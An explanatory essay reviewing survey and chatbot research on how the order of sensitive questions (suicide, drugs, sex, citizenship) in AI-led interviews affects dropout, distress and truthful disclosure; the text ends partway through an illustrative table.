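# How the order of sensitive questions in AI-led conversations affects user harm and honesty

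## Sensitive questions and the outcomes that order can change

In an AI-led conversation, the system decides what to ask at each turn. Such systems now conduct research interviews, health questionnaires and supportive chats, and in all of them the system must eventually choose when to bring up suicide, abuse, drug use, sex or money. For example, a user might write, "I've been sleeping badly for about a month." The assistant could ask about work, which few people mind, or about mood, suicidal thoughts, or whether anyone has hurt the user in the past. All four questions relate to bad sleep, and a careful interviewer might ask all of them in time. But a user who would admit to suicidal thoughts after ten minutes may quickly deny them if asked after two, and another user may leave before the ten minutes are up.

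An order effect is a change in answers, distress or dropout caused only by a question's position in the sequence. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires with fixed wording, and some comes from clinicians. Few researchers have varied question order in a chatbot, so designers of AI interviewers have to rely on findings from rather different settings.

### What makes a question sensitive

A sensitive question is one that people may avoid or answer falsely. Survey researchers mostly follow the 2007 review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan), which gives three reasons a question can be sensitive. The question may be intrusive because people think the subject is nobody else's business. The truthful answer may be socially undesirable, and so embarrassing to give. Or answering may risk exposure to an employer, a relative or the police. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*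 (Yan, 2016) gives income and number of sexual partners as examples of intrusion, voting and discrimination as examples of social desirability, and marijuana use as an example of exposure.

These sources of sensitivity do not affect the same people. Brown, Heggeness and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census*, point out that an intrusive question can offend anyone, whatever their answer would be. Fear of exposure, however, may depend on whether the truth would put the person at risk. A noncitizen has more to fear from a citizenship question than a citizen does. Yan similarly distinguishes questions that are sensitive for everyone to be asked from those that are sensitive only for some people to answer.

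In the exchange about sleep, the suicide question is sensitive for all three reasons. It is personal, many people are ashamed of the answer, and the user may suspect that the system will alert someone. The work question is harmless for most users, but it may be the hardest of the four for someone who lost a job last month and has told nobody. The assistant cannot tell these users apart before it asks, which limits how useful any fixed ranking of questions from mild to intrusive can be.

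Question order can affect honesty about drugs or sex only if people's willingness to lie depends on where the question comes. Tourangeau and Yan concluded that misreporting in surveys is common and largely situational, depending on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and on how the researcher has designed the survey. People misreport more or less deliberately, to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. Who or what asks the questions is one design feature that matters. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form, and checked their answers about poor grades against university records. False denials were most common with the live interviewer but still frequent in the other two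 groups. Order is another design feature, and it is much easier to change.

### Three settings

How much a badly timed question costs depends on why the conversation is taking place.

In a research interview, the person has agreed to answer questions for somebody else's purposes and usually knows the topic beforehand. The researcher wants complete and true data. Language models already do some of this work. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,800 web-survey participants to chatbots that could ask follow-up questions. The chatbots got more detailed answers but made the participants' experience slightly worse. Vulnerable people are largely missing from this research. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) leaves interviews with them to future work. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a platform for AI-led interviews, says the current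 version is not equipped to handle sensitive information from vulnerable groups and that most earlier AI-interview projects had no explicit safeguarding either. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), 17 interviewers worked with follow-up questions that a language model wrote during live interviews, while a second person chose which ones to pass on. The interviewers worried about harmful language, missing nonverbal cues and who would answer for any harm. Missing cues matter for question order because a human interviewer often judges from a face or a pause when to ask a hard question.

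Health screening exists to find people who need care. The person being screened expects personal questions, and a "yes" leads to action. Some items are gate questions, whose answers decide whether more detailed questions follow, so a false "no" means the detailed questions are skipped. A missed case is therefore more serious in screening than in a research interview, where the researcher may still get a usable average from imperfect answers.

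In an open-ended chat, the user has not agreed to an interview. For example, a user asks for help with sleep, and the assistant brings up past abuse. Often the user has seen no consent form and has only a vague idea of where the answers go. The conversation also has no fixed end, so the assistant may never get to ask a question it saves for later. Of the three settings, this one is the least like the questionnaires that supply most of the evidence.

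### Six outcomes

Order may change at least six things, and a sequence that improves one of them can make another worse.

The most obvious outcome is whether people stay. A single question can drive some of them away. Brown and colleagues cite a randomised trial of census forms in which asking for a Social Security number lowered the mail response by 3.4 percentage points, and by 6.2 points in areas where few people had responded before. Duke University's *Tipsheet* on sensitive questions warns researchers that a private question at the start makes people break off before they feel committed to finishing, and that one at the very end leaves them suspicious or offended. It recommends placing such questions between halfway and two-thirds of the way through. This is practitioners' advice, and the document cites no experiment to support it. It also assumes a questionnaire of known length, whereas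 an open-ended chat has no fixed length.

People who stay can still decline to answer. In *Disclosure decisions*, Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues (2026) found that participants answered 93.89% of the items in an online questionnaire when the questions became more intrusive and 89.75% when they became less intrusive. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true. Truthfulness is a separate outcome and the hardest to observe, because the researcher has to know the truth from another source.

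Distress is a separate outcome. A question can upset someone because of its content, because it comes abruptly, or because the conversation moves on and leaves them to deal with the memory alone. Clinicians call harm caused by the assessment itself iatrogenic. Dropout is a poor measure of distress, since some people stay out of politeness even though they are upset, and others leave just because they are busy.

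Over-disclosure means revealing more than the purpose requires, or more than the person later wishes they had revealed. A high answer rate can therefore be a bad sign. A question order that makes people comfortable enough to tell a job-interview chatbot about their medical history would score well on disclosure. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a paper on privacy controls in interview chatbots, asked participants afterwards whether they had worried about privacy, whether they had hesitated, how comfortable they had felt, and whether they would like to discuss sensitive topics with the chatbot next time. Such questions detect unease right after the interview but may miss regret that develops later.

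The last outcome is getting help in time. A question about suicide might be easier to answer after a week of building trust, but that is too late for someone in danger tonight. This outcome matters most in health screening and open-ended chats, and much less in a research interview on a harmless topic.

### Why a higher answer rate is not proof of honesty

A high response rate to a sensitive question doesn't show that the answers are honest. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) let online participants win two dollars by predicting the roll of a die. Participants made the prediction in their heads, rolled, and then reported whether they had been right, so nobody could tell who had cheated. About one in six would be right by chance, so subtracting one-sixth from the share who claimed a win gives an estimate of the share who cheated. That estimate was about 25%. Some participants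 later got a direct question about whether they had reported honestly. Fewer than 1% skipped it, but only about 10% of the cheaters admitted cheating.

In another version of the game, participants had to roll a six on a digital die, and it was obvious that the researchers could record the result. About 5% cheated, and about 70% of the cheaters who were then asked directly admitted it. The answer rate was almost the same in both games, but the share of cheaters who told the truth was seven times as high in this one. The size of that gap is uncertain because the 70% figure is based on only about 20 people, and people who cheat when they could be caught may be unusual. But it is clear that most answers can be false even when nearly everyone answers.

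A rise in admissions does not prove greater honesty either, though many studies in this field assume it does. Höglinger and Jann also tried the crosswise model, in which respondents see the sensitive question next to a harmless one about a parent's birthday and report only whether their two answers match. In the prediction game it gave the highest estimate of cheating, a little over 15%, so on that assumption it would have ranked as the best technique. Almost 30% of the cheats admitted it, but so did 10.7% of the people who had not cheated. Out of 100 players, that makes about seven true admissions and eight false ones.

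A plain question in a chat involves no such puzzle, but chatbots can produce false positives in another way. In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, language-model chatbots produced slightly too many false positives when they sorted people's answers into categories, which the researchers attributed to respondents' tendency to agree. If a model asks "It sounds as if you've been feeling hopeless, is that right?", some people may well say yes just to be polite.

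Pressure also raises the answer rate. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, gave 625 students at German universities one of three versions of an online questionnaire on partnership and sexuality. The first let students skip any question, the second required them to answer every question, and the third required a response but let them choose "prefer not to answer". Of the 80 students who tried to skip a question and could not, 35% quit. Of those who reached the end, 25% said they had answered some questions dishonestly. When "prefer not to answer" was available, these figures were 9% and 13%.

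That comparison makes the option look somewhat better than it is, because the 80 had selected themselves by trying to skip. In the randomly assigned groups, 14.1% of students who had to answer dropped out, against 9% of those who saw an option to decline, and the difference was not significant. The rates of reported faking were 24.3% and 13%. Among students who could skip silently but saw no option to decline, the rate was 20.7%, almost as high as among those who had to answer. This may not carry over to chatbots, but if it does, an assistant would do better to tell users they may decline than just to let them skip questions silently. The faking figures are self-reported and exclude students who quit, since they never reached the question about faking.

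### Counting truthful reports

A simple identity connects staying, answering and honesty:

truthful reports = people affected × share who reach the question × share of those who answer truthfully

The people affected are those whose true answer is "yes". A refusal counts as a failure to answer truthfully. Suppose that 100 users of a sleep assistant have had suicidal thoughts (this figure and those below are invented).

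| | Early placement | Late placement |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the question | 95 | 80 |
| Share of those who answer truthfully | 60% | 75% |
| Truthful reports | 57 | 60 |
| Deny it or decline to answer | 38 | 20 |
| Leave before the question | 5 | 20 |

Late placement yields only three more reports of suicidal thoughts than early placement, and four times as many people drop out before the question. If only 76 people reached the late question, the two placements would tie at 57 reports, and with fewer than 76 the early question would do better. Early placement also leaves up to 38 people recorded as having no suicidal thoughts, and readers may believe those records even where they are wrong. Late placement leaves 20 people with no recorded answer, but readers can see that the answers are missing.

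Both shares refer to affected people, so a designer who watches only the overall dropout rate may misjudge both. Yan notes that people with undesirable behaviour or attitudes are especially likely to stay out of surveys on sensitive topics. If they are also especially likely to drop out of a conversation, a system could keep 90% of its users overall but a much smaller share of affected users, whose answers are most needed.

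The second share can rise even if no one becomes more candid. Suppose the 15 extra people who leave before the late question would all have denied their suicidal thoughts. Then 80 people reach the question and the same 57 tell the truth, so the truthful share rises from 60% to 71%. Most of the apparent gain in honesty in the example could come about this way. An experimenter who compares only the people who answered could therefore mistake what is largely a change in who stayed for a change in candour. It is safer to compare truthful reports as a share of everyone who started.

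Methods that make answers more truthful can also reduce the number of people who answer, at least in surveys. In *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010) studied a survey of university alumni that began by telephone and moved some people to a recorded voice or a web form. Answering without an interviewer reduced false reports, but people dropped out during the switch, and for some questions that loss cancelled the gain. The study compared ways of asking questions, not the order of the questions. It also found that false answers tended to be the largest source of error for undesirable characteristics, while missing people mattered more for neutral or flattering ones. This is a weak reason to put truthful answers ahead of the number of people who answer when the questions are about drug use or suicidal thoughts.

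The identity gives every truthful report the same weight, regardless of when it arrives or how hard it was for the person to make. That may be good enough for a research interview about past drug use, but it isn't for a question about suicide, because asking late in the example gains three truthful reports while making everyone else who is willing to tell the truth wait longer for help.

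## How an earlier question changes a later answer

In the sleep-assistant example, more users told the truth about suicidal thoughts when the question came late. In practice, this requires something earlier in the conversation to change what the same person is willing or able to say. Survey researchers have studied such changes since at least the 1940s. Their experiments used questionnaires rather than chatbots, so the mechanisms they suggest probably apply to AI-led conversations better than the effect sizes do.

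### Four steps from question to answer

To answer a question, a person has to understand it, recall something relevant, form a judgment and report it. *Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) argues that people form an answer when they hear the question rather than simply looking up a stored opinion. If so, whatever the previous question brought to mind can influence the next answer.

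The simplest way an earlier question changes a later answer is by bringing something to mind. Suppose the assistant asks about arguments at home and then asks, "How have things been lately?" The arguments are fresh in the user's mind and may affect the answer more than if the assistant had asked the general question first.

An earlier question can also change what a later one seems to mean. In ordinary conversation people rarely ask the same thing twice, so a user who has just described their marriage may take "How is life in general?" to mean everything except the marriage. According to the Pew Research Center, people tend to leave out the specific topic when they answer the general question, though there are exceptions.

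An earlier question can give people a standard of comparison for their later answers. After a question about heroin, a user may think a nightly joint is hardly worth mentioning.

Social pressure mostly affects the last step, reporting. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters, probably because they felt they had to treat both sides alike. Wanting to be consistent can have a similar effect. A user who has said they drink "now and then" may underreport last week's total to match. An earlier question can also make users suspicious. After a question about immigration status, a harmless question about who lives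 in the house may look like part of an investigation, and the user may leave someone out.

### Assimilation and contrast

Bless and Schwarz (2010) classify these influences by direction. In an assimilation effect, the judgment moves the same way as the information that came to mind, as when thinking about a happy part of life makes people more satisfied with life as a whole. In a contrast effect, the judgment moves the opposite way, as in the heroin example.

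The classic experiment on assimilation is in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991). The researchers asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship (the part) and with their life (the whole), in random order. The answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. The researchers thought that asking about the relationship first had brought it to mind, so people used it to judge their lives.

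A replication with 7,460 participants, published in 2018, did not reproduce this result. The correlation was 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. Among the 470 participants who were asked these questions at the start of the session, as in the original, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and records this one as failed. The original experiment is now weak evidence that being reminded of something by an earlier question changes how people rate their lives.

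A contrast effect in questions about abortion has replicated much more consistently. In a 1979 American survey, 60.7% of people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first. Only 48.1% supported it when the question followed one about abortion in the case of a likely serious birth defect. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 samples in 12 countries and found a statistically significant effect in 12 of the samples.

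Nobody is sure why this order effect happens. The birth defect may make the other reason look weak by comparison, or people may assume that the second question excludes birth defects. But when earlier researchers asked people to explain their answers to the second question, no one mentioned birth defects. Neither explanation should apply in countries where people found the two reasons about equally good, yet the effect appeared in some of those countries too. So an order effect can be reliable even when researchers don't know which step of answering produces it.

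### Putting a number on it

As a number, an order effect is the difference between two averages:

order effect on B = mean answer to B when A comes first − mean answer to B when B comes first

Researchers have to assign the two orders at random, so that the groups differ only by question order and chance. For a yes-or-no question, the mean is the share who say yes, so the effect in the 1979 abortion survey was 48.1 − 60.7 = −12.6 percentage points.

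Question order can change individual answers without changing the average. If a question about relationships makes happy couples rate their lives higher and unhappy couples rate them lower, the average rating may stay the same even though nearly everyone's answer has changed. Such changes can show up in the correlations that Schwarz and colleagues compared. Similarly, an early question about abuse might make some users more willing to disclose it and others less willing, without changing the overall share who say yes.

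### The alcohol trial

The trial most directly relevant to sensitive health questions is about drinking. *The effect of question order on outcomes* (Bendtsen, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) used Google ads to recruit people searching for phrases such as "I drink too much". It randomised 7,334 people across all 24 possible orders of the same four blocks of questions. One block was AUDIT-C, a three-question screen for usual drinking, scored from 0 to 12. The trial counted a score of 5 or more as hazardous or harmful drinking. The other blocks covered drinks on each day of the past week, quality of life, and the harms of drinking (17 questions on problems, injuries and emergency care).

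People who answered the harms questions before AUDIT-C scored 0.69 points higher on it than people who answered them afterwards (95% interval 0.42 to 0.96). The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was enough to move some people over the cut-off for hazardous or harmful drinking. The odds of being over the cut-off were 1.33 times as high among people who answered the harms questions first. Since about 61% of the whole sample were over it, this means roughly 65% of that group, compared with 58% of the other.

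Several other blocks also affected each other:

| Block that came first | Later measure | Change, available answers only | Change, with imputed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of drinking | AUDIT-C score | +0.69 | +0.35 |
| Quality of life | AUDIT-C score | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Past week's drinking | AUDIT-C score | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| AUDIT-C | Alcohol in the past week | −9% | −8% |
| AUDIT-C | Problems score (0 to 45) | −1.14 | −1.02 |
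| Quality of life | Problems score (0 to 45) | −1.13 | −1.04 |
| Harms of drinking | Quality-of-life score | −0.98 | −0.71 |

The estimate for the past week's drinking on AUDIT-C is the least certain, because its interval just includes zero. The researchers found no clear order effects on reported injuries or emergency visits, though the estimates for emergency visits were imprecise.

The last column matters because many people dropped out. Of those randomised, 2,078 answered nothing, and only 3,544 drinkers completed AUDIT-C. Bendtsen and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with imputed data, estimating each person's missing answers from the answers that person had given. The effect of the harms questions on AUDIT-C fell by half. The odds ratio for hazardous or harmful drinking fell from 1.33 to 1.14, and its interval (0.99 to 1.31) now included 1, which means no effect. If the overall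 rate of such drinking stayed the same, an odds ratio of 1.14 would correspond to about 60% in one group and 63% in the other.

Both effects of asking about harms first shrank noticeably, while most of the others barely changed. Part of the reason may be a change in who stayed, as in the sleep-assistant example. In some orders, people faced 17 questions about harm before AUDIT-C, and lighter drinkers may have quit before reaching it. The imputed figures are safer to quote, though imputation could not include people who answered no questions.

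Dropout also depended on the order. Of those randomised, 52% abandoned the questionnaire, and fewer did so when it opened with questions about how much they drank (AUDIT-C) than when it opened with quality of life or harms. Among those who quit, the odds of quitting during the harms block were 1.71 times the odds of quitting during AUDIT-C, and the odds for the quality-of-life block were 1.47 times as high, after adjustment for how many questions people had answered. Most people would not call questions about general health very intrusive, so embarrassment probably doesn't fully explain the dropout. The researchers suggest that people had come prepared for questions about their drinking and found the others less relevant or more demanding. If so, a sequence that moves from mild to intrusive questions could still lose people when the mild ones seem irrelevant.

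The trial didn't test why the answers changed. Bendtsen and colleagues suggest that people adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones, or that questions about harm made them think harder about their drinking. People looking for help may have just had an unusually heavy week, and those who had just described their usual drinking may have reported an amount for that week that was closer to their usual one.

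Earlier trials don't agree with these results. In one, people who first reported their recent drinking were less likely to screen as hazardous drinkers (odds ratio 0.83), the opposite direction to the change Bendtsen and colleagues found, but this was an unplanned analysis in a trial of something else. Another trial found no sign that questions about dependence and problems changed later reports of drinking, but its list of problems was less detailed. The effect of asking about harms first is therefore plausible but needs replication.

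### Experiments that found little

*Evaluating context effects on PHQ-8 somatic item scores* (Hu, Carrier and colleagues, 2026) found that question order made almost no difference to answers about sleep in a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8. The study included 851 people with scleroderma, a chronic disease that can itself cause fatigue, poor sleep and changes in appetite. The PHQ-8 asks about these three symptoms among questions about mood. Half the patients got the standard form, while the rest got the three physical questions earlier and separately, with nothing to link them to depression.

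The researchers expected higher scores when the physical questions stood alone, because patients who realised the topic was depression might leave out tiredness they blamed on their disease. But the difference was 0.05 points on a nine-point range (95% interval −0.29 to 0.38), which rules out any large effect. Neither group saw the questionnaire's title, so patients could infer the topic only from the neighbouring questions. The patients completed online assessments every three months, and many had probably answered these questions before. Someone telling a chatbot about their sleep for the first time may have a less settled answer.

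Results are similar for attitude questions. *Where to place sensitive questions?* (d'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz, 2025) analysed five experiments that measured prejudice against Black people, Muslims or women. People answered the prejudice questions before or after the main task, and in three of the experiments some answered them in a separate survey beforehand. Placement did not significantly change the prejudice scores or the average result of the main task in any experiment.

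The experiments did show some more complicated patterns. In one with 885 white Americans, people with low racial resentment supported the goals of Black Lives Matter more after reading a feminist description of the movement than after a nationalist one, but only if the resentment questions came afterwards. Among people with high resentment, the difference appeared only if those questions came first. These patterns were inconsistent across the experiments, and nearly all of those in the experiment on attitudes to Muslim immigrants disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) also found no order effect when 874 members of a German online panel were asked about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

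These null results concern attitudes and fairly ordinary symptoms, so they are weak evidence about admissions of drug use or abuse, which people have more reason to hide. In d'Urso and colleagues' experiment on Muslim immigrants, 303 people answered the prejudice questions in the first survey, and 29.7% of them did not return a week later. This dropout may matter more for chatbots than the null results do, because an assistant that saves a hard question for another day may lose many users too.

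### When one question makes the others threatening

In 2018 the American government planned to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and Baum and colleagues tested how it would affect the other answers. They gave 9,035 people an online questionnaire modelled on the census form. A random half also had to say whether each household member was an American citizen.

Respondents who were asked about citizenship skipped 30.0% of the remaining questions, compared with 26.9% for those who were not asked. Among Hispanic respondents born in Mexico or Central America, the rates were 19.2% and 9.0%. The rates hardly differed among those born in Puerto Rico or Cuba, who are mostly citizens. This pattern suggests fear of exposure more than irritation at a longer form. Respondents who were asked about citizenship also identified fewer household members as Hispanic, 31.0% instead of 35.0%. Skipped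 questions may explain part of that drop, since a blank did not count as Hispanic.

One group never got the question, so this is not strictly an order effect. But a question people don't expect can't affect answers they have already given, so for those answers, asking it last is the same as not asking it. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of the effect on other answers that an assistant could avoid by leaving a threatening question until the end.

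The official test produced a much smaller average effect. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* describes a randomised trial at 480,000 addresses, in which 51.5% of households responded when the form included the citizenship question and 52.0% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, although more people broke off the online form when it included the question. Brown and Heggeness later matched these addresses to government records. Their paper, *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response* (2024), reports that response fell most in households with noncitizens who were not eligible for a Social Security number, and that the question led people to leave household members off the form.

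The citizenship question on the form came after the first person's details and before the second person's. People who opened the paper version could see the question straight away, while online respondents saw it only when they reached it. A chatbot is more like the online form. By the time users realise where the questions are going, they have already told it something, and they can protect themselves only by leaving or by changing what they say next.

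### Bias or better recall

An order effect shows that the answers depend on the sequence, but it does not show which sequence gives the truer answers. If there is a true value, the effect is the difference between two errors:

order effect on B = average error when A comes first − average error when B comes first

In the alcohol trial, 17 questions about harm may have helped people remember drinking they would otherwise have left out. People generally under-report how much they drink, so the higher scores could well be more accurate. However, dwelling on the harms may have led some people to exaggerate. Blood tests or daily diaries could help settle this, but the trial used neither.

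The citizenship experiment is easier to interpret. Random assignment made the two halves of the sample alike on average, and a question about citizenship cannot change how many Hispanic people live in a house, so the lower count is an error. Order effects on opinions are harder to interpret because a person's satisfaction with life, for example, may have no exact value apart from what they happen to be thinking about. If so, it makes little sense to call one order biased and the other correct.

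A question's position can also affect the answer, whatever the earlier questions were about. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey on the value of health gains for children, points out that later answers may be more accurate because people have learned how the questions work, or less careful because they are tired. Both effects could influence the answer to a sensitive question at the end of a long conversation.

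### One user gets one order

Surveys usually deal with this by randomising the question order. Averaging over many random orders keeps any single order from deciding the result, and comparing the groups that got different orders shows how large the order effects are. Randomising does not correct errors that occur in every order, so if people under-report their drinking whatever the order, the average will still be too low.

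Randomising does less for an individual user, who hears the questions in only one order and cannot unhear them. Suppose a user would score 5 on AUDIT-C after the harms questions and 4 before them. The average over many similar users would be 4.5, but the order would determine whether this user gets advice about hazardous drinking. Bendtsen and colleagues recommend that studies at least give everyone the same questions in the same order. That makes users comparable, but it may give all of them the same error.

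An assistant that adapts to its users makes order effects harder to detect. If it tends to ask about harms early when someone already sounds like a heavy drinker, users who got the harms questions first will report more drinking even if the order had no influence. To isolate the effect of order, designers would have to randomise some of the assistant's choices about what to ask first. They would need thousands of users to detect an effect as small as 0.35 points on a 12-point scale.

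## Starting with mild questions or with intrusive ones

An assistant with several personal questions to ask can start with the least intrusive and work up (rising order) or start with the most intrusive and work down (falling order). Experiments support both orders, and researchers have a plausible explanation for each. Nearly all of these experiments used online questionnaires or forms.

### The case for rising order

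According to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, people getting to know each other begin with superficial topics and move on to private ones as the relationship develops. Each person keeps judging whether the exchange has been satisfying enough to go further. A stranger who opens with "How many people have you slept with?" skips the superficial topics and gives the other person no chance to make that judgment first.

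Disclosure depends largely on reciprocity. When one person reveals something, the other tends to reveal something similar, which encourages the first to reveal more. Themistocleous's doctoral thesis, *Examining the factors that influence the voluntary disclosure of information by consumers* (2016), cites research suggesting that sharing facts does little to build intimacy, while sharing feelings and private opinions does more. If so, a few warm-up questions about someone's phone company may do little to prepare them for a question about sex.

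The best-known demonstration of gradual disclosure is an experiment that Arthur Aron and colleagues published in 1997. Pairs of strangers took turns answering 36 questions that became more personal over 45 minutes, and afterwards they felt closer than pairs who had made small talk. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rising order, because the small-talk pairs got different questions and the personal content alone could explain the result. It also measured closeness rather than truthfulness, and both strangers answered the questions, whereas only one person answers a questionnaire.

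Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether a computer could get people to reveal intimate information. In her first experiment, both reciprocity and question order affected how likely they were to do so. To create reciprocity, the computer gave some information about itself before each question. For example, before asking "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?", it explained that it could run at 266 MHz, that most users never needed such speed, and that it "rarely gets used to its full potential". People revealed more after such remarks than when they got only the questions. Moon also argued that easy questions warm people up for harder ones. Her program followed a script, but it is the closest to a chatbot among the early experiments on question order.

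Moving from mild to intrusive questions may also work for a reason unrelated to intimacy. People who agree to a small request often become more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020), in *A Digital Foot-in-the-Door*, tested this on people signing up for a digital bank. People gave more information and were more likely to become active users when the requests became steadily more intrusive than when they came in another order. Spreading the requests over several pages also helped.

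The researchers asked for details such as name, address and email, according to BGU (2020), a news release from their university. Few people are ashamed of such details, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people admit to drug use. People signing up for a bank also have a reason to finish the form, whereas a chatbot user can leave halfway and may already have got what they came for.

### The case for falling order

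Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found the opposite. In their Study 2a, people revealed more when the questions became less intrusive than when they became more intrusive. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which the first questions set the standard by which people judge the rest, so a moderately intrusive question seems mild after a very intrusive one. This contrast effect, like the one in the heroin example, could make a nightly joint easier to admit.

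Three more studies tested whether anchoring explains the effect. In Study 2b, order affected how intrusive people judged the questions to be, as anchoring predicts. In Study 2c, prompting people to think about privacy at the outset changed the effect of order. In Study 2d, the effect also changed when people had to consider how intrusive a different set of questions was. The Study 2d result fits anchoring well, because the second set gives people something else to compare with. Tiredness or growing trust would not obviously produce that result.

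People's views about privacy seem easy to shift in other ways. *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) found that the value people put on the privacy of their data depended markedly on the order in which they considered offers for that data.

Anchoring is similar to the door-in-the-face effect, in which people who have refused a large request become more willing to grant a smaller one, but anchoring requires only a comparison, not a refusal. Themistocleous and colleagues describe the result of Study 2a as a foot-in-the-door effect, which is confusing because that term normally refers to starting with a small request.

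If anchoring is the right explanation, asking questions from most to least intrusive helps only with the questions after the first. An assistant with just one very sensitive question, such as whether the user has thought about suicide, therefore gains little from this order. To make that question seem mild, it would first have to ask something even more intrusive that it has no need to know, which could upset the user and would invite over-disclosure. Anchoring also suggests that asking many trivial questions first may make the sensitive one seem worse.

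### Twenty-seven versions of one questionnaire

In the experiment by Themistocleous and colleagues, 1,276 people in the UK answered the same 18 questions for a fictional company called DataACC, whose main business was acquiring personal information. To rank the questions, the researchers had first asked another group to rate how invasive each one was out of ten. The average rating was 7.9 for number of sexual partners, 7.6 for household savings, 6.5 for having tried illegal drugs and 1.7 for weekly restaurant visits.

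Raters often disagreed about how intrusive the questions were, so the ranking did not match everyone's view. The question about having had cancer averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so some people must have found it very intrusive and others hardly intrusive at all.

The 27 versions of the questionnaire combined three question orders with three kinds of message about how many other people had answered and three kinds of statement before each question. About 47 people got each version. Every question had a "prefer not to disclose" option, and the outcome was the share of questions that people answered:

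| Order | Share answered | Questions answered, out of 18 | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 93.89% | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| Random | 91.42% | 16.5 | 1.5 |
| Falling | 89.75% | 16.2 | 1.8 |

People answered 4.14 percentage points more of the questions in rising order than in falling order, or about 0.75 of a question more per person. That is small compared with 18 questions, but it means people declined about 40% fewer questions in rising order. People also answered significantly more questions in rising order than in random order, while falling order was not significantly worse than random. People differed greatly in how much they answered, and order accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation.

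These averages leave out people who gave up. Of the 1,415 people recruited, the researchers excluded 139 who did not finish or took too long, and they did not report how many came from each order. If falling order made more people quit, its true disadvantage is larger than the table shows.

The averages also combine all 18 questions, so they don't show which ones people declined. When the questions went from most to least intrusive, people may have declined only the intrusive ones at the start. Themistocleous and colleagues suggest instead that an early refusal carries over to the milder questions that follow. This matters to a designer because a user who becomes guarded may withhold many answers instead of just one.

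### Saying why a question matters

The statements before each question had a separate effect on how many questions people answered. Some participants read a reason for each question, such as that the company was asking about foreign travel because it wanted to send them offers and reduced travel prices. Others read an irrelevant fact, such as that the company operated in 17 countries, and the rest read nothing. People who read reasons answered 93.25% of the questions, compared with 90.88% for those who read irrelevant facts.

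The published figure for people who read nothing is 91.95%, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 90.95%. The overall average for the same 1,276 people should not depend on how they are grouped. Weighted by group size, it is 91.68% when they are grouped either by question order or by the messages about other people. When they are grouped by statement, it is 92.02% with the published figure and 91.68% with the corrected one. The correction also fits the paper's own test, which showed practically no difference between people who read irrelevant facts and people who read nothing (p = 0.997). With the corrected figure, giving a reason added about 2.3 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question, rather than 1.3 points.

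The reasons given for asking were not always reassuring. In the version Themistocleous describes in the thesis, the company said it was asking about illegal music downloads "for profiling purposes". A more considerate reason might work better, but the experiment did not compare different reasons.

The irrelevant facts had no measurable effect, even though Moon's computer had succeeded with facts about itself. One difference is that her computer's remarks led up to the question. For example, a remark about its unused potential introduced a question about disappointment. DataACC's facts included one about naming its central computer after the one in a Stanley Kubrick film. For a chatbot, a short, true reason for asking is probably better than small talk about itself.

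Themistocleous and colleagues also conclude that giving reasons works best when questions go from mild to intrusive, but their statistics do not support this. Among people who got reasons and no message about others, those who started with mild questions answered 95.15% of them, and those who started with intrusive ones answered 91.79%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006 for this difference, but its t statistic of 1.607, with 91 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval, −0.79 to 7.53 percentage points, also includes zero.

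Another p-value in the same table is wrong. Combining rising order with reasons and messages saying that most other people had answered did 4.22 points better than rising order alone. The published p-value for this difference is 0.000, but the t statistic of 2.192 corresponds to about 0.03. The difference is still significant, though much less certain than the published value suggests.

Even a correct p-value of 0.006 would have shown only that rising order beat falling order among people who got reasons. Showing that reasons work best in rising order would also require evidence that they made a bigger difference in that order than in the others. These problems do not affect the main comparison of the three orders, where the averages and p-values agree.

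### Why the experiments might disagree

The simplest explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer as disclosure, including a false "no", while Acquisti and colleagues counted admissions. In *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011), the same three researchers explain why they use this measure. People with something to hide may skip a question or deny the behaviour, and either one lowers the count of admissions.

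An invented example shows how both results could be right. Suppose that 100 people who have tried illegal drugs answer in each order:

| | Rising order | Falling order |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 50 | 55 |
| Deny it | 44 | 35 |
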